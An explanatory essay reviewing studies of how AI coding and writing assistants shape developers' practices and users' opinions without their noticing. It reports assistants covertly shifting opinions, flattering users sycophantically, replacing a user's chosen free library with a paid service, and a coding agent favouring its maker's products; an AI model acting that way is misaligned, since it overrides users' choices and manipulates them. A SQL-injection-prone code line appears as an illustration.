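The logs and the survey cover different people. The logs were anonymous, so nobody could compare a developer's answers with that developer's own behaviour. Only 23 of the 62 respondents used JetBrains AI Assistant, while 42 used ChatGPT and 29 used GitHub Copilot. One respondent, a system architect, said that AI had ended context switching because there was no longer any need to search the web. That may be accurate, even though the average AI user in the logs switched windows more often.

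An average also does not show how many people changed. If half of the AI users had not changed at all and the other half had added 204 deletions every month, the average would still be 102. "No change" would then be the right answer for half of the users, and half of the respondents gave that answer.

The changes that developers did report mostly matched the logs. For editing, 27 people reported an increase and four a decrease. For outside code, 23 reported an increase and 12 a decrease. Reports were nearly even, 16 to 13, only for context switching, where Sergeyuk and colleagues call the trend in the logs slight.

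The survey and the logs also measured different things. A deletion in the logs can be one press of the backspace key, but the survey asked how often people edited or modified their code. Someone who types more will press backspace more, without necessarily revising more often. Based on the trends, AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters, and non-users made about 10, so a good part of the rise in deletions may reflect more typing. The rise in outside pastes amounts to about one more per working day after two years, which few people would remember.

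The comparison with non-users is weak too. A "non-user" may have used ChatGPT in a browser or another company's assistant. AI users also had to be active in every month from April to October 2024, while non-users had to be active only in October 2022 and October 2024. The researchers counted a month without activity as zero, and only non-users could have such months near the end. This alone would make the AI users' activity seem to grow faster. The researchers also fitted a single straight line to the whole period, which doesn't show whether the growth began when people started using the assistant.

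Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that logs and surveys are not interchangeable measures and that early adopters may have been busier people. JetBrains adds that the study did not aim to establish causes. The gap between the logs and the survey answers suggests that some developers may not notice changes in their work, but it does not show that any individual developer missed one.

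The logs also end in 2024, when assistants mostly completed code and answered questions in a chat. A developer who hands a whole change to an agent may type very little, so newer logs could show the opposite trend. Sergeyuk and colleagues still expect the gap between perception and behaviour to persist, because they attribute it to people's limited ability to assess their own past, whatever the tool. Testing that requires measuring belief and behaviour in the same people.

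### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose, with equal odds, whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic models that were current in early 2025.

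The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Because some tasks were harder than others, the researchers adjusted for the developers' own forecasts:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

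Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI tools and 0 if not. The slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17, since e^0.17 is roughly 1.19.

The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression of the tool's effect conflicted with their own records. For the tasks with suitable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the reported times. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

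One possible reason is that working with AI was easier. A developer said it "felt like less effort", and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems. If people judge time partly by effort, an easy hour may seem shorter than a hard one. But a third developer noticed no difference in effort, and the trial did not test this explanation.

The slowdown itself is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the study for that reason. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where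 they expected AI to help most.

Whether developers still overestimate their gains is less clear. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The follow-up experiment measured nothing close to that, but it involved different people, mostly earlier tools and a skewed selection of tasks. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work. METR suspects that they had its earlier trial in mind. If so, people adjust their judgement when they learn how unreliable it can be. Becker and colleagues' trial remains the only study METR knows of that both surveyed people and measured their productivity in the field.

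That trial concerns speed, not practices. Someone can misjudge how long a task took and still know that they have begun to write more tests. It also doesn't cover security, where false confidence can do more harm. A few of METR's developers did notice changes in their practices, though the evidence is only anecdotal. One said that without AI he would probably not have put so much effort into getting his project's Python tooling right. In the follow-up, some said that the amount of documentation or tests they chose to create depended on whether they could use AI.

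### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The closest experiments that measure both influence and awareness in the same people are on writing. Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others had one that suggested how their text might continue, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in favour of social media with one group and against it with the other.

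People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts, even though they wrote 63% of their sentences without any of the assistant's words and accepted only 11.5% whole. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

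Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. The question was poor, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. About 34% of those it agreed with said that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those it disagreed with.

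Many of those who denied any influence on their opinion may have been right, because only about ten percentage points more people gave the favourable assistant's answer than in the control group. Jakesch and colleagues also did not record people's opinions before the experiment. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, and these answers too had shifted somewhat towards the assistant's view.

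Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, corrected this in a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the effect.

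About 30% of people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. They are not a random sample, but their shift is more striking because they presumably disagreed with the assistant more than most.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, and those without one did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that most denied it had influenced them. This is much better evidence of unnoticed influence than the JetBrains study offers,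 because the same people gave the earlier opinion, the later one and the report of what they had noticed. However, the published averages do not show which of the people who denied being influenced had changed their minds.

### Warnings that did not work

In the second experiment, some people were warned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were told straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions.

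*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for chatbot advice. It tested labels on an assistant that flattered users by agreeing with them. A label that only identified the assistant as an AI changed neither users' view of it nor their susceptibility to its advice. More detailed labels that explained the flattery and its effects changed how users saw the assistant, but did not reliably make them less likely to follow its advice.

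A general warning to distrust AI may fail because people can be sceptical of it and still not realise how much it affects their decisions. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them as such.

Explicit labels can help people notice promotion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* asked 2,012 people whether they had perceived any bias or promotion while choosing products, a fifth of which were sponsored. About 11% said yes when the sponsored products merely had favourable positions, 22.3% when a chatbot actively promoted them, and 14.6% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. When the chatbot promoted the products with explicit labels, 39.9% said yes, though six in ten people still reported no bias or promotion.

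Knowing about a bias does sometimes protect people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics in a short conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. The difference may be that people can argue back when a chatbot argues a case, but a suggestion that completes their own sentence doesn't look like an argument.

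### From opinions to form labels

Code completion works much like these writing assistants. The finding about people who rejected every suggestion makes it more plausible that a developer could delete a suggested label and still start writing labels later.

In other ways, the experiments apply poorly to developers. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, on questions where people's opinions could move a little in either direction. A developer either labels a form field or does not, and can keep a suggested label without changing their mind about anything. The opinion surveys also came soon after the writing, so they did not show whether the shift lasted or became a habit. And the participants wrote their own text, while a developer using an agent may write no code at all, which gives them less opportunity both to absorb a practice and to notice it.

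Developers may also read code more critically than prose, though that is little help in noticing a label that doesn't affect whether the form runs. The writing experiments make it more believable that AI tools influence developers without their noticing, but they can't show how common this is.

### Why a change can go unnoticed

Where people direct their attention probably explains much of this. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, showing each of them a replay of the session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became central to the work and replaced thinking up ideas. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so they judged whether they agreed with an idea instead of looking for their own.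 Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers allowed for the words people had accepted directly.

A developer who has asked for a newsletter form likewise judges the suggestion by whether it produces one. That check doesn't depend on the label, so the developer can read and approve the line that adds it without considering it as a separate decision.

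An addition is also hard to recognise without some idea of what would normally be there. In the social media experiment, people noticed the slant three times as often when it contradicted their own view. Someone with firm opinions about form labels would likewise spot a missing or unexpected one, but someone who has never heard that fields need labels would see the extra line as just more HTML, the language of web pages. The developers who would gain most from an unfamiliar practice would then be the least likely to notice it. This may partly explain why only four of the 20 CodeA11y participants mentioned accessibility, since most of them did not know the guidelines.

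People also feel in control of what they could have changed. Bhat and colleagues found that writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and did not notice the assistant's influence. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman similarly says that writing with an assistant feels like expressing his own thoughts "with some aid". A developer who kept the label when they could have deleted it may reasonably regard it as their own choice.

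Even attentive developers seldom have anything to compare their AI-assisted work with. Nobody in METR's trial did the same task both with and without AI. In everyday work, developers see only the code the assistant helped write, not the code they would have written alone. If the change is gradual, comparing with last month's work doesn't help much either, because that work already contains most of the change.

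Developers may also misremember which ideas came from the tool. Zindulka and colleagues draw on the theory of *source monitoring*, which holds that people work out where an idea came from after the fact, because they do not store a reliable record of its source. They use remembered details, such as the effort of producing the idea or the setting in which they met it. When those details are weak, they go by how familiar or easy the material feels, and text from a language model is usually easy to read. Accepted suggestions are also in the same file as the person's own words, with nothing to distinguish them.

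This confusion is older than AI assistants. Zindulka and colleagues cite research on amateur programmers who often mistook copied code for their own. In Zindulka and colleagues' own experiment, people overestimated how accurately they had identified the source of ideas by 12%. A developer's confidence is therefore weak evidence of who first thought of a label.

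## What happens when the unrequested practice is a bad one?

Suppose the newsletter form now has to save each visitor's address in a database, and the developer asks an assistant for the code. The assistant might return this line of JavaScript:

```js
db.query("INSERT INTO subscribers (email) VALUES ('" + email + "')");
```

Or it might return this one:

```js
db.query("INSERT INTO subscribers (email) VALUES (?)", [email]);
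```

The first line pastes whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a database command, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by their own commands may be able to change the data. Programmers call this attack *SQL injection*. The second line sends the address separately, and the database treats it purely as text. The developer didn't ask for either method, and a test with an ordinary address will succeed with both, just as the form works with or without a label.

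### Less secure code, more confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave programming tasks to 47 people, about 85% of them students. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The analysis covered five tasks: encrypting text, signing a message, restricting a program to one folder, adding a record to a database, and formatting a number in C.

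In four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often. For encryption, 21% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it. The shares were 3% and 21% for signing, and 36% and 50% for the database. In the database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to injection, often by joining pieces of text as in the first line above. The paper's text gives 7% for the other group, but its results table implies 21%, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

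People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. One remarked, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Of the secure answers from this group, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant, Codex, had suggested.

The abstract's description of the code as significantly less secure is a little too strong. Across all the tasks, and after adjusting for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant. But the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds without it (p = 0.056), which narrowly includes no difference. Other early experiments gave mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Sandoval and colleagues in which an assistant raised the rate of critical security flaws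 by at most 10%. In another, by Asare and colleagues, Copilot improved security, but only on the harder problem.

### Forty-four professionals

Mousavi and colleagues then ran an experiment with 44 developers recruited through a freelancing website, all with at least a year's experience of Java. They gave the developers two tasks. The easier one was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. This task used OAuth, a standard that lets a program access someone's account without learning the password.

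Each developer did one job with GitHub Copilot and the other without AI, so 22 people did each job in each condition. The researchers told the developers that their programs would be judged on security as well as function. Two reviewers searched every program that worked, or nearly worked, for known security mistakes. The self-ratings below are counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | Gmail, with Copilot | Gmail, without |
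|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who believed their solution was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Developers who said it was not | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Copilot made a large difference to whether the Gmail program ran (p = 0.007), but nobody wrote a fully secure program with or without it. In the connection job, no program checked that the server's certificate, its electronic proof of identity, named the server the program was trying to reach. An attacker with a certificate for another site could therefore impersonate the server. In the Gmail job, every program left out the random value that ties Google's reply to the original request, along with other protections.

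Everyone failed, so the overall score can't show whether Copilot made security better or worse. A few mistakes varied slightly in frequency. With Copilot, 18 developers used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one, compared with 19 without it. One developer with Copilot and two without it wrote code that accepted any certificate.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk compared with unaided work. That is fair for any one program, but Copilot also doubled the number of working Gmail programs, all of them insecure. Only a working program can expose anyone's mail, so Copilot doubled the number that could.

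### What the professionals knew

The self-ratings differ from those in the Codex experiment. Developers believed they had solved the job securely in 31 of 44 cases both with and without Copilot. Three people said their code was insecure when they had Copilot, compared with eight when they didn't, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect. False confidence was common with or without AI. The ratings are also rough. Without Copilot, 14 people called their Gmail solution secure although only ten had a fully working one, so at least four were judging unfinished code.

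Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review of finished code, received advice about storing credentials safely and stopped without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot first gave code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use, and corrected it only when the developer asked for another check.

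Afterwards, the researchers added a request for a security review to 38 saved conversations. Copilot fixed the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%, but it did not mention several missing OAuth protections. The model could evidently produce some of the safer code but had not done so until asked. Similarly, the website-building agents described earlier never tested for accessibility. The version of Copilot they tested ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer assistants may well do better.

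Neither measure tests awareness in the sense used for form labels. A developer may worry about security without mentioning it to Copilot, and researchers can't tell which lines a developer noticed from their belief that the whole solution is secure. To test that, the researchers could have shown developers the code that opens the connection and asked what that code checked.

### From preventing flaws to catching them

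*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how people who know about security end up not asking for it. The researchers interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. They grouped the engineers by when they entered the profession: six before AI tools were widespread, four in 2022 and 2023 as the tools were spreading, and five from 2024 onwards.

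The engineers chose among three tasks, none of which mentioned security. One was to write the part of a web service that updates a user's profile. An engineer who writes this by hand has to decide how the program knows whose profile to change, and may think of impostors while doing so. An agent's code already contains that decision, so the engineer can catch a bad one only when reading the code. Bappy and colleagues call this a shift from preventive to reactive security. They argue that the tools encourage it by treating a request for code as a request for something that works, and that engineers must do the later check under time pressure.

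In one session, the agent's code took the user's identity from the incoming request itself, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The engineer noticed this at once. Another engineer finished a task, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a kind of attack he had not considered. Nobody else in the 14 sessions caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. The paper states repeatedly that everyone left security out of their first request, though one passage gives the number as 12 of the 14.

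The sessions are good evidence that engineers who know about security do not automatically mention it in their prompts. These engineers had just discussed security in an interview, which should have made them more likely to mention it. However, the stakes were low, and one man who was satisfied with his result said he would not have been satisfied with it at work.

The sessions are much weaker evidence that habits changed. The researchers did not watch anyone work without AI or observe the same engineers in earlier years, so any comparison with earlier habits relies on what people remember. Engineers who started in 2024 or later have no professional experience from before AI tools to compare with. Interviews can show how engineers explain their own habits, and a few had noticed a change. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and added that he no longer read line by line. Others disagreed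 about whether AI makes engineers less aware of security.

Bappy and colleagues also found that engineers' group did not predict whether they caught a flaw, and they consider this informative. But only two of the 14 engineers across the three groups caught one, which is too few to show hardly any pattern. The grouping is also doubtful, since two of the six engineers in the earliest group had only two years' experience when the study began in late 2025.

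### Languages and libraries nobody chose

Code that is vulnerable to injection is a mistake in any project, but a programming language, library or supplier can suit one project and not another. A developer who never made the choice has not considered whether it suits theirs.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to start five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. They named no language and collected 100 answers from each model for each project. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations. Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors, never appeared.

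The researchers also asked the models which language would be best for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A developer who asks for advice may therefore be given a different language from one who asks only for the code.

The eight models tested, all now old, showed a similar pattern in their choice of libraries. They used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of 305 small tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told them to use an external library, which probably inflates that number, although softer wordings gave similar preferences. A reference solution is also only one reasonable way to do a task.

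Ong and Vikati (2026) tested newer ones in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They gave Claude Code 2,430 requests, such as "add user authentication", in four newly started projects. Among the answers with an identifiable main choice, Claude Code picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94%, Stripe for payments in 91%, and shadcn/ui for interface components in 90%. Shadcn/ui is the library that v0's leaked prompt told its model to always try. Claude Code also often wrote its own solution where a developer might have bought one, as in 69% of the answers about switching features on and off.

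Some of the requests were direct questions about what to use, so the answers were recommendations the user wanted. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that a frequent choice may be the best tool, and that they used Claude Code itself to extract the choices from its answers. They also have a commercial interest, since their firm, Amplifying (2026), sells companies measurements of how often agents choose those companies' products.

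Agents that work on established projects have much less influence of this kind. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new library to the project's dependencies. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the few dozen in the earlier experiment. Existing code probably explains much of the difference, because an agent that edits a project tends to use what is already there. A model's defaults therefore matter most when a project starts, and later agents will follow whatever it chose then.

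### When the supplier changes

A default can also override a choice the developer has already made. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of its researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that controlled household devices by voice. The program used Dragonfly, a free speech framework. Gemini rewrote it to use Google Speech Recognition, which the paper calls a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the same bug and kept Dragonfly.

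The team then tested seven models on 17,014 prompts across 30 kinds of application. For new programs, they used the *Gini index* to measure how unevenly each model chose among the available suppliers. The index is 0 when a model uses all suppliers equally, and with ten suppliers it would be 0.9 for a model that always chose the same one. The median score was 0.80. Market share does not fully explain this. For cloud hosting, more than 30% of the programs used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft, although a market report put their shares at 32% and 23%.

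When the prompt already contained code, the models replaced its supplier in 2.00% of cases (11,582 times), with rates from 1.4% to 3.9% depending on the model. They did this most often when asked to fix a bug or translate code into Java, and rarely (0.3%) when asked for tests or new functions.

Some of these changes were probably sensible, since a program translated into Java may need a different library. Google was the most common replacement but accounted for only 14.9% of them. On a smaller set of prompts, many of them chosen because they had caused replacements, the model still replaced the named service about 10% of the time when told to keep it, compared with about 30% without that instruction.

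These results leave open whether a model favours its own maker, and *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) also notes that earlier work had not settled the question. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a direct test in which researchers gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent 25 unfinished programs that needed to call an AI model but did not specify which company's. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software in more than 80% of runs, and Codex chose OpenAI's in nearly all. The researchers then used invented figures to describe the rival's product as faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, while Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

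They also ran the same Claude model without the instructions that come with Claude Code. It chose Anthropic's software only 22% of the time, and 16% when the prompt favoured the rival, so most of the preference came from those instructions. The likely cause is the description of a Skill, an instruction file for working with Anthropic's software. The description only states when to load the file, but it appeared in the model's recorded reasoning as a reason to choose Anthropic. A coding tool can therefore favour its maker's products, which is worth a good deal of money to the maker, without any instruction to do so.

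### Do developers accept or notice these choices?

There is little evidence about developers. The experiments on languages, libraries and suppliers recorded what models produce, and no developer had to work with the results.

Zhang and colleagues showed replacements to 50 people with at least two years' experience in research or software development. Each person read two prompts and the models' answers, in which the supplier had changed, and voted on whether each answer followed the prompt acceptably. In 87% of the votes, the answer was acceptable. This does not support the paper's conclusion that 87% of participants could not directly notice the change, because the researchers counted votes rather than people and did not ask whether anyone had noticed a different supplier. A participant may have seen the change and thought it harmless. The researchers also did not compare these answers with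 ones that kept the original supplier, so it is unclear how much the change reduced acceptance.

The researchers then pointed out the change in the Dragonfly case, and 66% called it unnecessary, 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose, and 46% thought it made the experience worse. The first set of votes concerned a random selection of replacements, while this set concerned one striking example in which a free tool became a paid one, so comparing the two doesn't show that people object once they know about a change. The experiment does show that many people dislike a change like this one when someone explains it, though about a third still did not call it unnecessary.

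Maintainers' decisions on real projects provide a little more evidence. In Twist and Zhang's data, almost all the pull requests that added new libraries were in Python or C#. Maintainers merged these about 11 percentage points less often than agents' pull requests in the same language overall. They may have objected to the libraries, which are listed by name in a short, easily checked file. But a change that needs a new library is probably also larger and more likely to fail for other reasons. The libraries were mostly for testing and development, so these decisions are weak evidence of how people react to a new supplier.

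### Does inattention protect good and bad defaults equally?

Developers who accept code because it works, without checking it closely, let through harmful practices, such as a database command open to injection, as well as helpful ones, such as a form label. Nobody seems to have given the same developers a form with both an unrequested label and an unrequested security flaw and counted which they keep. Separate studies suggest, though, that the two kinds of practice are not equally likely to remain after the code is accepted.

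Part of the reason is that many security flaws are omissions. Nothing on the screen shows that a certificate check is missing, so a developer has to know that the code needs one. Developers who tidy the code can accidentally remove a helpful addition, as some CodeA11y participants did, but they can't accidentally add the missing check. A developer can keep a good label by leaving the assistant's code alone, whereas secure answers in the Codex experiment usually required substantial changes to it.

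Other unwanted defaults eventually cause visible problems. A paid speech service sends a bill, and a trading platform written in Python may be too slow. A developer who never noticed the original choice then has a reason to look for it, but by then much of the project may depend on it. A security flaw may cause no visible problem until somebody exploits it, though a reviewer or an automated scanner may find it first.

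## Does the practice remain when the assistant is taken away?

An assistant that labels every form field may teach developers to do the same, or it may only do it for them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving developers an assistant that adds a practice without mentioning it, then taking the assistant away and checking whether they keep the practice up. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people program with AI, lose it and then take a test. In most of them, people learned less from a task when AI did part of it. But those tests cover knowledge that the task required, whereas labelling is optional because a form works without it.

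### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 programmers used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Trio lets a program run several jobs at once, such as fetching one file while waiting for another. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

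They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The other was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. Twenty-six people, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the full solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and that a quiz would follow.

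Nobody could use AI for the quiz. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind the two tasks, and people had to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not write code.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The published effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the assistant very probably reduced what people learned, but it is uncertain by how much. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

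The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors independently of the assistant.

Their pilot studies also show how hard it is to take an assistant away. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

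### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns:

| What the person did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the assistant, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
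| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant check and repair code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. This does not show that asking for explanations protects learning, because only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, and people chose how to use it. Someone who already half understood the subject could ask better questions and would probably have scored well anyway, while someone who was lost had more reason to keep asking for fixes. Anthropic therefore draws no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

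*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of explanation itself. Some novices had to explain the AI's code to a second model before they could insert it, and others could insert it freely. The two groups built equally good programs. In a later repair task without AI, 39% of those who had explained the code failed, compared with 77% of those who had not.

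Typing the code by hand did not seem to help. In the Trio trial, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it, and their quiz scores were similar. Afterwards, some AI users wished they had paid more attention to the library, and one admitted to "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. The AI group also rated its own learning lower. People can apparently sense that they have understood little of a task, but that doesn't show them which line they overlooked.

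### A day, two days and a week later

Measuring what learners retain requires a delay between the task and the test. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) waited longer than a quiz straight after the task would allow in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*. They taught Python to 69 children and teenagers who had never programmed in a text-based language. Over seven sessions, the learners worked through up to 45 writing tasks, and 33 of the learners could use Codex to write the code. After each task, everyone had to change the finished program by hand.

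During training, the Codex group averaged 80.1% on the writing tasks and the others 44.4%. Then the researchers took away both Codex and the documentation:

| | Trained with Codex | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Next day: writing code | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Next day: changing code | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| A week later: writing code | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| A week later: changing code | 47.5% | 34.8% |
| A week later: errors per writing task | 1.58 | 0.99 |

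Only the difference in errors was statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it is weak evidence that the Codex group had forgotten more, because learners have less chance to make errors in tasks they skip. The other group skipped 33% of the tasks, compared with 14% for the Codex group. The Codex group's scores were, if anything, higher.

These learners may have kept up because they regularly worked without AI. Changing each program by hand forced them to read what Codex had written, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learning may have come from this. By contrast, a developer who accepts a form label seldom has to do anything with it afterwards.

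The benefit of Codex also depended on what learners already knew. Among those who had done well on an earlier test in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, the Codex group scored 86% on the code-writing tasks a week later, and the group without Codex scored 63%. Among the weaker half, the scores were 34% with Codex and 36% without. The groups had only 16 to 18 people each, but it makes sense that people get more from an example if they can already read most of it.

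A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computing students three short C problems, with either ChatGPT or web search without AI. The ChatGPT group scored 89% and the search group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

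The ChatGPT users had learned less by the end of the session, perhaps partly because they had spent about 16 minutes on the problems instead of 24, but they did not forget noticeably faster afterwards. Both groups answered the same questions twice, so the first attempt may have helped them remember the answers.

For one question, students had to recall a line of the code they had submitted. Straight after the session, 22 of the 26 search users could do so accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users. Two days later, 12 of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with only one search user. If so many students can't recall a single line of a short program, few developers are likely to remember one attribute on a form field. They might still recognise it, or write it again without remembering where they had seen it.

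Longer follow-ups are rare. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of personalised AI teaching in computer science in which most studies lasted a single semester, leaving long-term retention largely unknown.

### Websites built by an agent

The students in these experiments had to ask for code and put it in place. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, instead tested a coding agent that edits files directly. They asked 54 computing students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half used the agent, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

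The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations). Everyone then had to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their websites. They had the chatbot for this task but not the agent, so it did not test how they worked without AI. The agent users did only slightly better, despite starting from better code.

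Balepur and colleagues calculate that agent users would have done worse than chatbot users if the two groups' first websites had been equally good. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the agent affected how good the first website was. A chatbot user with an excellent website was therefore probably a stronger programmer than an agent user with an equally good one.

Half of the 12 questions resembled the recognition test that a study of unrequested practices would need. Students had to identify elements and functions from their code, or choose which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. However, the researchers took the correct answers from parts of the code that the task had required students to change. In at least one case, the agent had added features nobody requested, including extra styling for the game board. Questions about such additions would have shown whether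 students noticed them.

Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. The groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the first group had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand.

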